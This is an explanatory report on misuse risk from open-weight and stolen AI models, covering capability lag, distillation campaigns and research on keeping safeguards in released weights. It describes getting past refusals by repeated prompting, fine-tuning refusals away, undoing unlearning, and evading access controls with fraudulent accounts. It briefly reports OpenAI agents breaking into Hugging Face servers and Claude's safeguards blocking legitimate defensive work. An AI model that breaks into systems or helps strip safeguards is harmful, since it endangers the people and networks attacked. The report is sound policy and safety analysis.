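# Misuse risk from open-weight and stolen AI models

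## What do a model's weights allow that an API does not?

A large AI model consists mostly of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Training sets their values, which then determine how the model behaves, including what it knows, how well it writes code, and which requests it refuses. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can run the model and alter it. Members of the public can get this file if the developer publishes it, and thieves can get it by breaking into the developer's computers. The misuse risk from open-weight and stolen models is the risk that some of these people, whom the developer can neither see nor stop, will use a model to cause harm, above all through cyberattacks and biological weapons.

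A closed model's developer keeps its weights private. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's strongest GPT models are closed. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, is a large recent example. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. On the cyber tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the frontier models have always been closed, and the best open-weight models have been some months behind.

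An "open-weight" release provides less than a fully "open source" one, which would also include the training data and code an outsider needs to rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. This difference hardly matters for misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, points out that access to the weights lets someone repurpose a model whether or not they could have trained it themselves.

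People use a closed model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model on someone else's computers. A chat website works the same way. The company's software checks which account sent the text and may screen it before the model computes a reply. More software may screen the reply, and the company can keep a record of the exchange. The user receives only text. When people run a model on their own machine, there are no account checks, screening or records unless they set them up. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compared an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

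### What becomes of each safeguard

Model-level safeguards are built into a model's weights, so every copy includes them. System-level safeguards are the software and staff around a hosted model, and a download includes neither. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore run the model without system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers of a hosted service cannot turn off. The developer of a hosted model can turn them off without changing the model. American and British government evaluators relied on this in 2026 when they compared Kimi K3 with American closed models. TechInformed reports that they ran the closed models with system-level safeguards disabled, although the versions on public sale have them enabled.

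The main model-level safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples until it declines harmful requests. When the French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026), it claimed an average refusal rate of 96.6% on three public sets of harmful requests. That would be the highest of any open-weight model, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). The figure is Mistral's own and applies to the model as released. Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the model, and AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally declined AISI's cyber tasks, mostly those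 in reverse engineering, the testers got past the refusals without fine-tuning by asking again a few times. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless, according to research cited by Özcan and colleagues.

Input and output filters are separate programs, often small models called classifiers, that check requests before the main model reads them and replies before the user sees them. They also flag a good deal of legitimate work. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, records that on an 80-task coding benchmark that includes some cybersecurity and safety-related tasks, Claude Fable 5 switched to a fallback on 13 tasks and refused one, while 10 tasks triggered the cyber guard on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters run on the developer's servers, so a copy of the weights doesn't include them. Mistral warns users of Large 4 about this and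 tells teams that host the model themselves to build their own protections. A company with customers to protect will probably do so, but someone planning an attack has no reason to.

Monitoring covers a longer period than filtering. A company that keeps records can look for patterns across weeks of requests or across several accounts, including patterns in which no single request looks alarming. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News notes that Anthropic could discover this partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. When an open-weight model runs on a private machine, the developer receives no records, so it does not learn that misuse has happened and cannot find out how common it is.

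Identity checks and bans also work only when people have to use the model through the company's servers. A hosted service can ask customers who they are, reserve a riskier version for customers it has vetted, and close the accounts of those who abuse it. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts in the case above. Mistral controls access to a specialised variant of its model by offering it early to corporate partners, but anyone can download the general weights. A ban does not stop someone from running the model on their own computer.

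When a developer fixes a flaw in a hosted service, every user gets the fix and cannot decline it. Anthropic, for example, used what it learned from the misuse of Claude to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better-protected version, but copies that people have already downloaded don't change, and people who want to exploit the flaw are the least likely to update.

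Hosted models and published weights differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. A company can switch off a hosted model, and a government can press the company to limit access. In June 2026, the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A developer that regrets publishing weights can take down the download page, but anyone who already has the file can pass it on. AISI concludes that open release of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Because release cannot be undone, the developer has to base the decision on whatever its tests have shown by that day. Özcan and colleagues worry that, with so little systematic testing before release, society may learn that a model was dangerous only after people have misused it. They also acknowledge that, as of July 2025, nobody had seen widespread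 catastrophic misuse of open-weight models.

Developers attach licences to published weights, but these deter only people who worry about being sued. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this as an example of how hard such terms are to enforce. Kimi K3's licence deals mostly with commercial use. It requires larger businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and TechInformed notes that its commercial conditions do not apply to internal use.

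### Tricking a service and holding a copy

Hosted models can still be misused. People regularly find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. A developer will not catch all of them, and some may do harm before anyone notices. But a person who jailbreaks a hosted model is using a system the developer controls. Each failed attempt can leave a record, the developer can close the account at any time, and a jailbreak that works may stop working once the developer has studied it.

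Hosted models can be jailbroken too, but someone with a copy of the weights can try as often as they like in private and keep using whatever works. AISI, for example, repeated its requests to DeepSeek V4-Pro until the model complied. Monitoring on a hosted service can pick up a long run of refused requests, but nobody else sees them on a private machine. Once the owner of a copy has found a prompt that works, or has trained the refusals away, no later decision by the developer affects that copy.

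### How capability spreads

A model's capabilities can leave its developer's control in three ways. In an open release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights, usually after refusal training and some testing. In a theft, an intruder or an insider copies the weights of a closed model and can then use them privately, sell them or publish them. The third way is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another and requires no access to the original's weights. Someone sends many requests to a strong hosted model, then trains their own model to produce similar replies. The result is a different set of weights that reproduces part of the original's behaviour. The new model runs without the filters and monitoring on the original developer's servers, and if its maker publishes it, anyone can download capabilities that the original developer meant to keep behind an API.

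Open release is the only one of the three that the developer chooses, and it has real benefits. Users can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the provider, and adapt it to their own work. They pay only for computing. In AISI's tests, a long simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, against an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A provider also cannot change or retire a model that its users already hold, which mattered more in Europe after the American restrictions of June 2026. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires access to the weights. Defenders also benefit. After OpenAI's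 agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, safeguards on Claude blocked Hugging Face from reverse engineering the attack, as though that work were itself an attack, so the company used open-weight models to investigate. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that they broaden defence and help people find and repair vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier.

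Most people who use a large open-weight model never download it. They send requests to a third-party host, a company that runs the published weights on its own servers and sells access. Like the developer of a closed model, a host can filter requests, keep records and ban users, but a user it turns away can try another host. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that on the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, seven providers were already selling it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Moonshot could in principle use its licence to require more of large hosts, since a hosting business with revenue above $20 million over twelve months must sign an agreement with it. But this condition doesn't cover smaller hosts, and private users can run the model without a host.

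### What running a large model takes

Private use of a model as large as Kimi K3 requires substantial hardware. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Moonshot stores most of them at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, and at that size the full set would take about 1.4 terabytes. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes. According to AMD's guide to running the model on its chips (AMD, 2026), the bulk of the model and the scaling factors that the 4-bit format needs take up 1,446 gigabytes, and parts that Moonshot keeps at higher precision account for the rest.

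The weights are easy to store. They fit on a single large disk and download in about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder, because the weights must be held in the fast memory of the chips that do the arithmetic. Kimi K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its parameters are divided into 896 blocks per layer, and each layer uses only 16 of them for any one token. The computation for each token therefore involves only about 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters. But the next token may use different blocks, so all of them must stay loaded, and the design does little to reduce the memory needed.

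An ordinary graphics card has far too little memory to hold the model. AMD's guide spreads it over eight data-centre accelerators (specialised AI chips), each holding about 205 gigabytes of weights out of a capacity of about 309. The easiest arrangement with Nvidia's chips is a server of eight B300s, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the launch notes for vLLM, a free program that runs AI models. The notes add that the model barely fits on one such server and that the slightly older B200s require sixteen chips. Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators for production use, according to the cloud company Northflank (2026), but that advice is for businesses with many simultaneous customers, and a small group with one purpose can manage with a single server of eight B300s.

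It can rent one instead of buying it. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* listed a B300 at $9.50 an hour on demand in November 2026, or $76 an hour for eight, a little over $1,800 a day. Nebius had charged $7.85 until the end of September, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Older chips also work. In July 2026 Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's H100s for $64 an hour, though vLLM's recipe does not list H100s as suitable. The model was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started. These are vendors' own accounts of what a competent engineer can do, and a novice might not manage the same. Still, a small criminal business could afford these sums, and so could some individuals.

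For light use, running a model privately costs more than paying a host to run it. vLLM's fastest reported speed for a single user, on sixteen of Nvidia's newest accelerators, is 370 tokens a second. That is about 1.3 million tokens an hour, for which a host would charge around $20. Someone who pays $76 or more for that hour either has many requests to run at once or wants nobody to read them. The cloud company that rents out the machines still has a record of the customer, but it does not handle requests to the model as an API provider does.

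Small models can run without rented hardware. A model with 7 billion parameters, a four-hundredth of Kimi K3's size, takes up about 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter and runs on an ordinary laptop without an internet connection. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were around 400 times the size of others. Larger models are often more capable, though size is an imperfect guide, so most people would need to rent hardware, for some tens of dollars an hour, to run the most capable open-weight models. When someone runs a model on their own laptop, no cloud company is involved and no business has a record of it.

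## How far do open-weight models trail the frontier, and why do they catch up?

A model's capability limits how much harm someone can do with a private copy, so it matters how soon open-weight models match the best closed ones. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching a level of capability and the first open-weight model matching it. People who discuss AI policy often put it at six to twelve months. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 are shorter, but several probably understate the lag.

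### How to compute a lag

An open-weight model's lag on a test can be measured as the time from when a closed model first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model came out. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out in mid-June 2026. It scores 51 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer who writes as yaroslavvb, reports that GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.4 on this index. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, so the lag is 3.4 months.

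The best closed model in that comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag measures how old a level of capability was when open-weight developers reached it, so it always describes a gap that has already closed. It doesn't show when an open-weight model will make up the remaining nine points. Treating "3.4 months" as a forecast assumes that open-weight developers will take as long to catch up this time as they did last time.

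The gap in score and the gap in months can also change independently. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and a few ECI scores show how this happens.

| Model | Weights | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 |
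| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |

Kimi K2.6 had a lag of five months at release, measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to pass K2.6's score. It was 6.1 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later, the score gap jumped to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by only three days. If neither side had then released anything for half a year, the score gap would have stayed at 7.8 points and the lag would have more than doubled. A short lag can therefore coincide with a large difference in capability after a sudden jump at the frontier.

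### The lag in general capability

In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. It repeated the analysis for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

For the 2026 figure, Epoch calculated a lag for each day of the period and averaged the results. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and counted back to the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. This differs from measuring the lag only on the day a model comes out, because the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model replaces the leader.

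The measured lag depends on what counts as "not significantly better". ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch randomly resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is lenient, since a model can lose in 94% of resamples and still pass. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose from four months to six.

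The gap in points also fits a lag of six months better than one of four. Epoch compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, an advance that took OpenAI eight and a half months. It becomes plausible that an open-weight model matches the frontier model after roughly four months, and more likely than not after roughly six.

The rise from three months to four is harder to interpret because the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one covers five months, in which only a few open-weight models took the lead. The scores have also shifted between editions of the index. In 2025 Epoch compared its 7-point gap to the one between two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, but those models are less than three points apart in the 2026 table.

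Epoch warns that its figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the index leaves out closed models that lack enough public results, including some unreleased ones. Missing open-weight models can also make the figure too high. DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the strongest open-weight releases of April 2026, has no score in Epoch's table.

### The lag in cyber capability

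AISI has tested more directly for misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, used other organisations' data to put the general lag at four to eight months. In July 2026, AISI published its own measurements of cyberattack skills and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as frontier closed models that were four to seven months older. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

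The study had two parts. One consisted of 70 narrow tasks, each of which tests a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting a vulnerability, attacking a website, breaking cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorts them by the person who could typically solve them:

- 18 tasks suit a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst who knows little about security.
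- 25 suit an apprentice with roughly one to three years in the field.
- 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years.
- 8 suit an expert with more than ten.

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI chose these 70 tasks from a suite of 96 so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It reports that the comparison models stayed the same when it used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

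GLM-5.2's average success rate was close to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, a lag of about four months. The rates were also close at all four difficulty levels, which matters because an average can hide failure on hard tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

For the other part, AISI used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack by itself. The study describes one in detail, "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about 20 computers across four subnets, or separate sections. The attack starts with the intruder already inside the network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded the average number of steps it completed.

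GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new. AISI saw broadly the same pattern on its other ranges.

AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer of them. The results also don't show why models stall. A model may lack the hacking skill that the next step requires, or it may lose track of what it is doing during a long job. The ranges are also easier than a well-defended network because they have no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. But every model had these advantages, so they affect what a completed step implies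 about attacks on real networks more than they affect the lag between open-weight and frontier models.

The open-weight models were much cheaper than the Opus models on the narrow tasks, as they were on the range. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. At these prices, someone could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus 4.5. Extra attempts help with tasks the model sometimes solves, but not much if it always gets stuck at the same step.

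AISI cautions that its study covers only cyber skills and does not support conclusions about biology or other fields. The study also compares open-weight models with closed models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. The results cannot be used to predict whether, or how quickly, open-weight models will make similar jumps.

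### Why the measurements disagree

GLM-5.2's lag behind the frontier depends on the test used to measure it. It was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and nearly seven months behind on "The Last Ones".

A combined index depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch also has a cyber index, built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, the code that takes advantage of a weakness. An attacker also has to find the weakness, and a model could be further behind at one task than the other. A general index such as the ECI includes subjects that have little to do with attacks.

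Developers can also train towards a test when its questions are public, or when they know what sort of question to expect. The score then rises more than the underlying ability. Epoch considers this a plausible reason why open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected it of Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose published scores typically matched or trailed those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote in *Import AI 465* that the model had "some brittleness which smells to me like 'benchmaxxing'". Clark's company competes with Moonshot, and he was giving an impression rather than test results. Still, AISI does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks, which should make them harder to train towards, and the lags it measures are mostly longer than Epoch's headline figure.

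Long tasks probably widen the lag because small weaknesses add up. Suppose one model completes each step of a 32-step attack 98% of the time and another 95%, and a single failure ends the run. The first model would finish 52% of its runs and the second 19%. Real models can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so these numbers only illustrate how two models can look nearly equal on short tasks and far apart on a whole attack.

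Tests may also understate a model's ability if testers put too little effort into elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out its full ability. AISI made no special effort at this with the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker with the weights and a few months could adjust the prompts and tools, and even train the model further for a single purpose. A customer of a closed service can do this only as far as the developer allows. The effective lag for such an attacker may therefore be shorter than the measured one.

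All these lags are counted from the day a closed model becomes available, but developers have working models before then and sometimes never release them. Epoch's table, for example, includes a Google DeepMind mathematics system that is marked as unreleased and has no score. Every lag would be longer if counted from the day the capability first existed inside a company, but outsiders can't easily establish how much longer.

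Some estimates seem to disagree only because some give the gap in months and others in capability. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. That is compatible with the four-month lag AISI reported, because the best closed models had improved a lot in those four months.

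Given these measurements, a lag of six to twelve months seems too long for benchmarks and short cyber tasks. Six months is about right for long autonomous attacks, and for general capability if open models must clearly match frontier ones. The range fit cyber skills in 2025, based on AISI's figure of six to ten months, but none of these measurements reaches twelve months.

### Why open-weight developers catch up

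Developers can nearly match a frontier model soon after its release with much less computing. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, although it labels this figure speculative. Its estimate for Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, within two points of GPT-5. The efficiency gain is larger over a longer period. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, took about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used for the original GPT-4, from 2023, and scores some 20 points higher.

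Part of the saving comes from better methods. Z.ai released GLM-4.6 in September 2025 and GLM-4.7 that December. Epoch estimates that both took the same amount of computing to train, but GLM-4.7 scores about three points higher. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so this is only weak evidence that Z.ai improved its data or its training. Models may also begin to help with the engineering. Moonshot had Kimi K3 write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for AI chips, and reported that it matched or beat the speed of the standard tools on some tests. Clark points out that Moonshot did not claim to have used the compiler in training K3.

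Developers also learn from one another's releases. Moonshot promised a research paper along with the weights of Kimi K3, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study how it was built. Kimi K3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, as do Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 4. Knowing that an approach works helps competitors even if they don't have the details. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. By the end of May 2025 DeepSeek had an open-weight reasoning model within a point of o1 on the ECI.

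Open-weight developers also have more computing power than they used to. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Moonshot nearly doubled the computing power it used to train a model, from about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations for Kimi K2 to 5.8 × 10²⁴ for K2.5. DeepSeek roughly tripled its total between V3 in December 2024 and V4-Pro in April 2026. These totals are still far below Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

Low training costs can mislead, however, if a developer has borrowed from somebody else's model. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the efficiency of Chinese developers "did not rest on engineering alone" but also on distillation.

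### How much of it is distillation?

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's replies, gives a developer worked solutions that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error or pay people to write. The stronger model can also provide the reliable scores needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever scores well.

Anthropic says that Chinese developers have used Claude in both ways. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges (Fortune, 2026). According to The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude’s capabilities*, Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, mostly about coding and software tool use, and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot, on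 similar skills and on vision. DeepSeek's share was only a little over 150,000, but it included tasks in which Claude graded answers against a set of criteria. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

Anthropic made the largest accusation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, which eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* dates to 10 June. It accused operators linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Reuters saw the letter, and Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reports that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That is more than it had attributed to the other three companies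 together. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, no more than a busy programmer might make, which may be why such traffic is hard to detect. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators were targeting software engineering and agentic reasoning, the ability to plan and carry out work over many steps. If that is right, they were collecting material on the kind of work where AISI found the longest lag.

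The American government has taken the companies' side. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint advisory issued on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese AI companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. The agencies said that the activity had begun by late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also described companies sending requests by several routes and buying premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious'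 AI Distillation* (2026).

China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless. It said distillation "is a common practice" among AI companies worldwide, including American ones, and accused the United States of double standards and of seeking a monopoly. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately reply to AP's requests for comment. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the state newspaper Global Times named MiniMax and StepFun as the other two companies in the advisory and objected that the agencies had published no evidence.

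The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models, and the agencies acknowledged in their announcement that it is legitimate and useful, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. Anthropic objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms of service and the use of Claude from regions where it does not offer it. These objections concern permission, which has little bearing on the lag because a model learns just as much from replies obtained with permission as without it.

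How much distillation shortens the lag is uncertain. Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own servers, but outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to particular companies. The counts are also a poor measure of distillation's effect. DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in the February accusation, yet it makes some of the strongest open-weight models. A proper test would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the distilled material and one without, and none of the accusers has published such a test. Distillation probably saves its users months of work on particular skills. The agencies have not made public enough evidence to support their stronger claim that it is the core of the strategy.

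A company that only distills another company's model can't get ahead of it, because it must wait for access to the model before collecting replies and then spend time training on them. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar point when he said that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us", though a company that also does its own research could still overtake.

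### What could make the lag longer

Blocking distillation should make the lag grow noticeably with the next generation or two of models if the agencies are right about its importance, but would change little if the ministry is right. Closed developers will find it difficult to block when the requests come from thousands of accounts that each look like a normal customer. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the government's plan will worry Chinese laboratories much, and Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current American export controls don't cover distillation.

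The controls do cover advanced chips. They have not stopped Chinese developers from using more computing for each model, but they may have slowed the growth. Their effect on the lag depends on how much of the frontier's progress comes from scale. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about fifty times its estimate for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores slightly higher than Grok 4 on the ECI with about a hundredth of the computing. As long as better methods can make up for a gap that large within months, a shortage of chips will delay followers less than one would expect from the difference in computing alone.

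The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. Alibaba released the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025, but in spring 2026 it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API. Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark a year later. Muse Spark scores 155.1 on the ECI, three and a half points above Kimi K2.6. If Meta had published its weights at release, the lag on the index would have dropped to about two months. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 in these comparisons come from only three companies, Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. If all three kept their next models closed and no one took their place, the lag would grow by a month every month, though people could still use the open-weight models already released.

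## Can a released model be made to keep its safeguards?

A downloaded model keeps only the safeguards trained into its weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI tested how well these work by running a downloaded copy of the model on its own cloud servers, with refusal training intact and no filters added.

One set of 30 requests asked for help with cyberattacks and made the malicious or unauthorised purpose plain. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed.

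GLM-5.2 behaved differently when the request did not state a harmful purpose. In ExploitBench, a public test, a model receives a flawed version of the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser and the patch for the flaw, and has to build an exploit. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards. Both legitimate security researchers and attackers do this work, so a model that reacts mainly to stated intentions has little reason to refuse. Lack of skill limited GLM-5.2's help with exploits more than its safeguards did. On the full test, it captured 21% of the available flags, which mark progress towards control of the program, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57%.

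GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored only whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, so the results don't show whether the answers were correct. The American models had their system-level safeguards switched on, so the comparison reflects what users of each model would encounter. Refusal training alone might have been less effective at limiting the American models' answers.

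The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. Differences in task wording may explain why CAISI saw more refusals from GLM-5.2 than SaferAI did.

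CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because it used only prompts and did not modify the weights. Modifying the weights to remove refusals is cheap, and the modified model keeps most of its capability.

Stripped models have become common. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models stripped by one method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The maker of one stripping tool claims in The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* that people have used it to make more than 3,500 models since 2025, with 13 million downloads in total. One person can download a model many times, and many of the listed models are probably versions of the same few originals. Neither count measures how many people use stripped models to cause harm, but anyone who wants a model without refusals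 can probably find one ready-made.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It changes when the model gives an answer, but the knowledge behind the answer stays in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier study by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of capabilities that it barely alters. Because the change is so small, a little further training can undo it.

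Removing a model's safeguards cannot expose knowledge the model never learned. An attacker has to find or write the missing material and then train the model on it. That takes more training and, for dangerous subjects, some expertise in choosing the material. Researchers have therefore tried to limit what models know about particular subjects, either by removing knowledge from a finished model or by keeping it out from the start.

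### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning means trying to remove knowledge from a model after pretraining. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that text about an unwanted subject produces random-looking internal activity, while other text produces much the same activity as before. Another, circuit breaking, pushes the activity produced by harmful text away from its original pattern.

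These methods work quite well until someone fine-tunes the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers can consistently undo the best unlearning and safety-training methods within dozens of steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights after the model processes a small batch of examples. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used RMU to suppress a model's medical knowledge. The treated model started out much worse at predicting medical text than models that had seen little medicine in pretraining, but it improved almost as soon as fine-tuning began. RMU seems to have made the knowledge hard to reach without removing it.

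In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning and tries to train the model so that these attempts fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) used this approach to restrict knowledge about weapons and to protect refusals. It reported that its method was the first to withstand the attacks tested, and concluded that progress on the problem was tractable.

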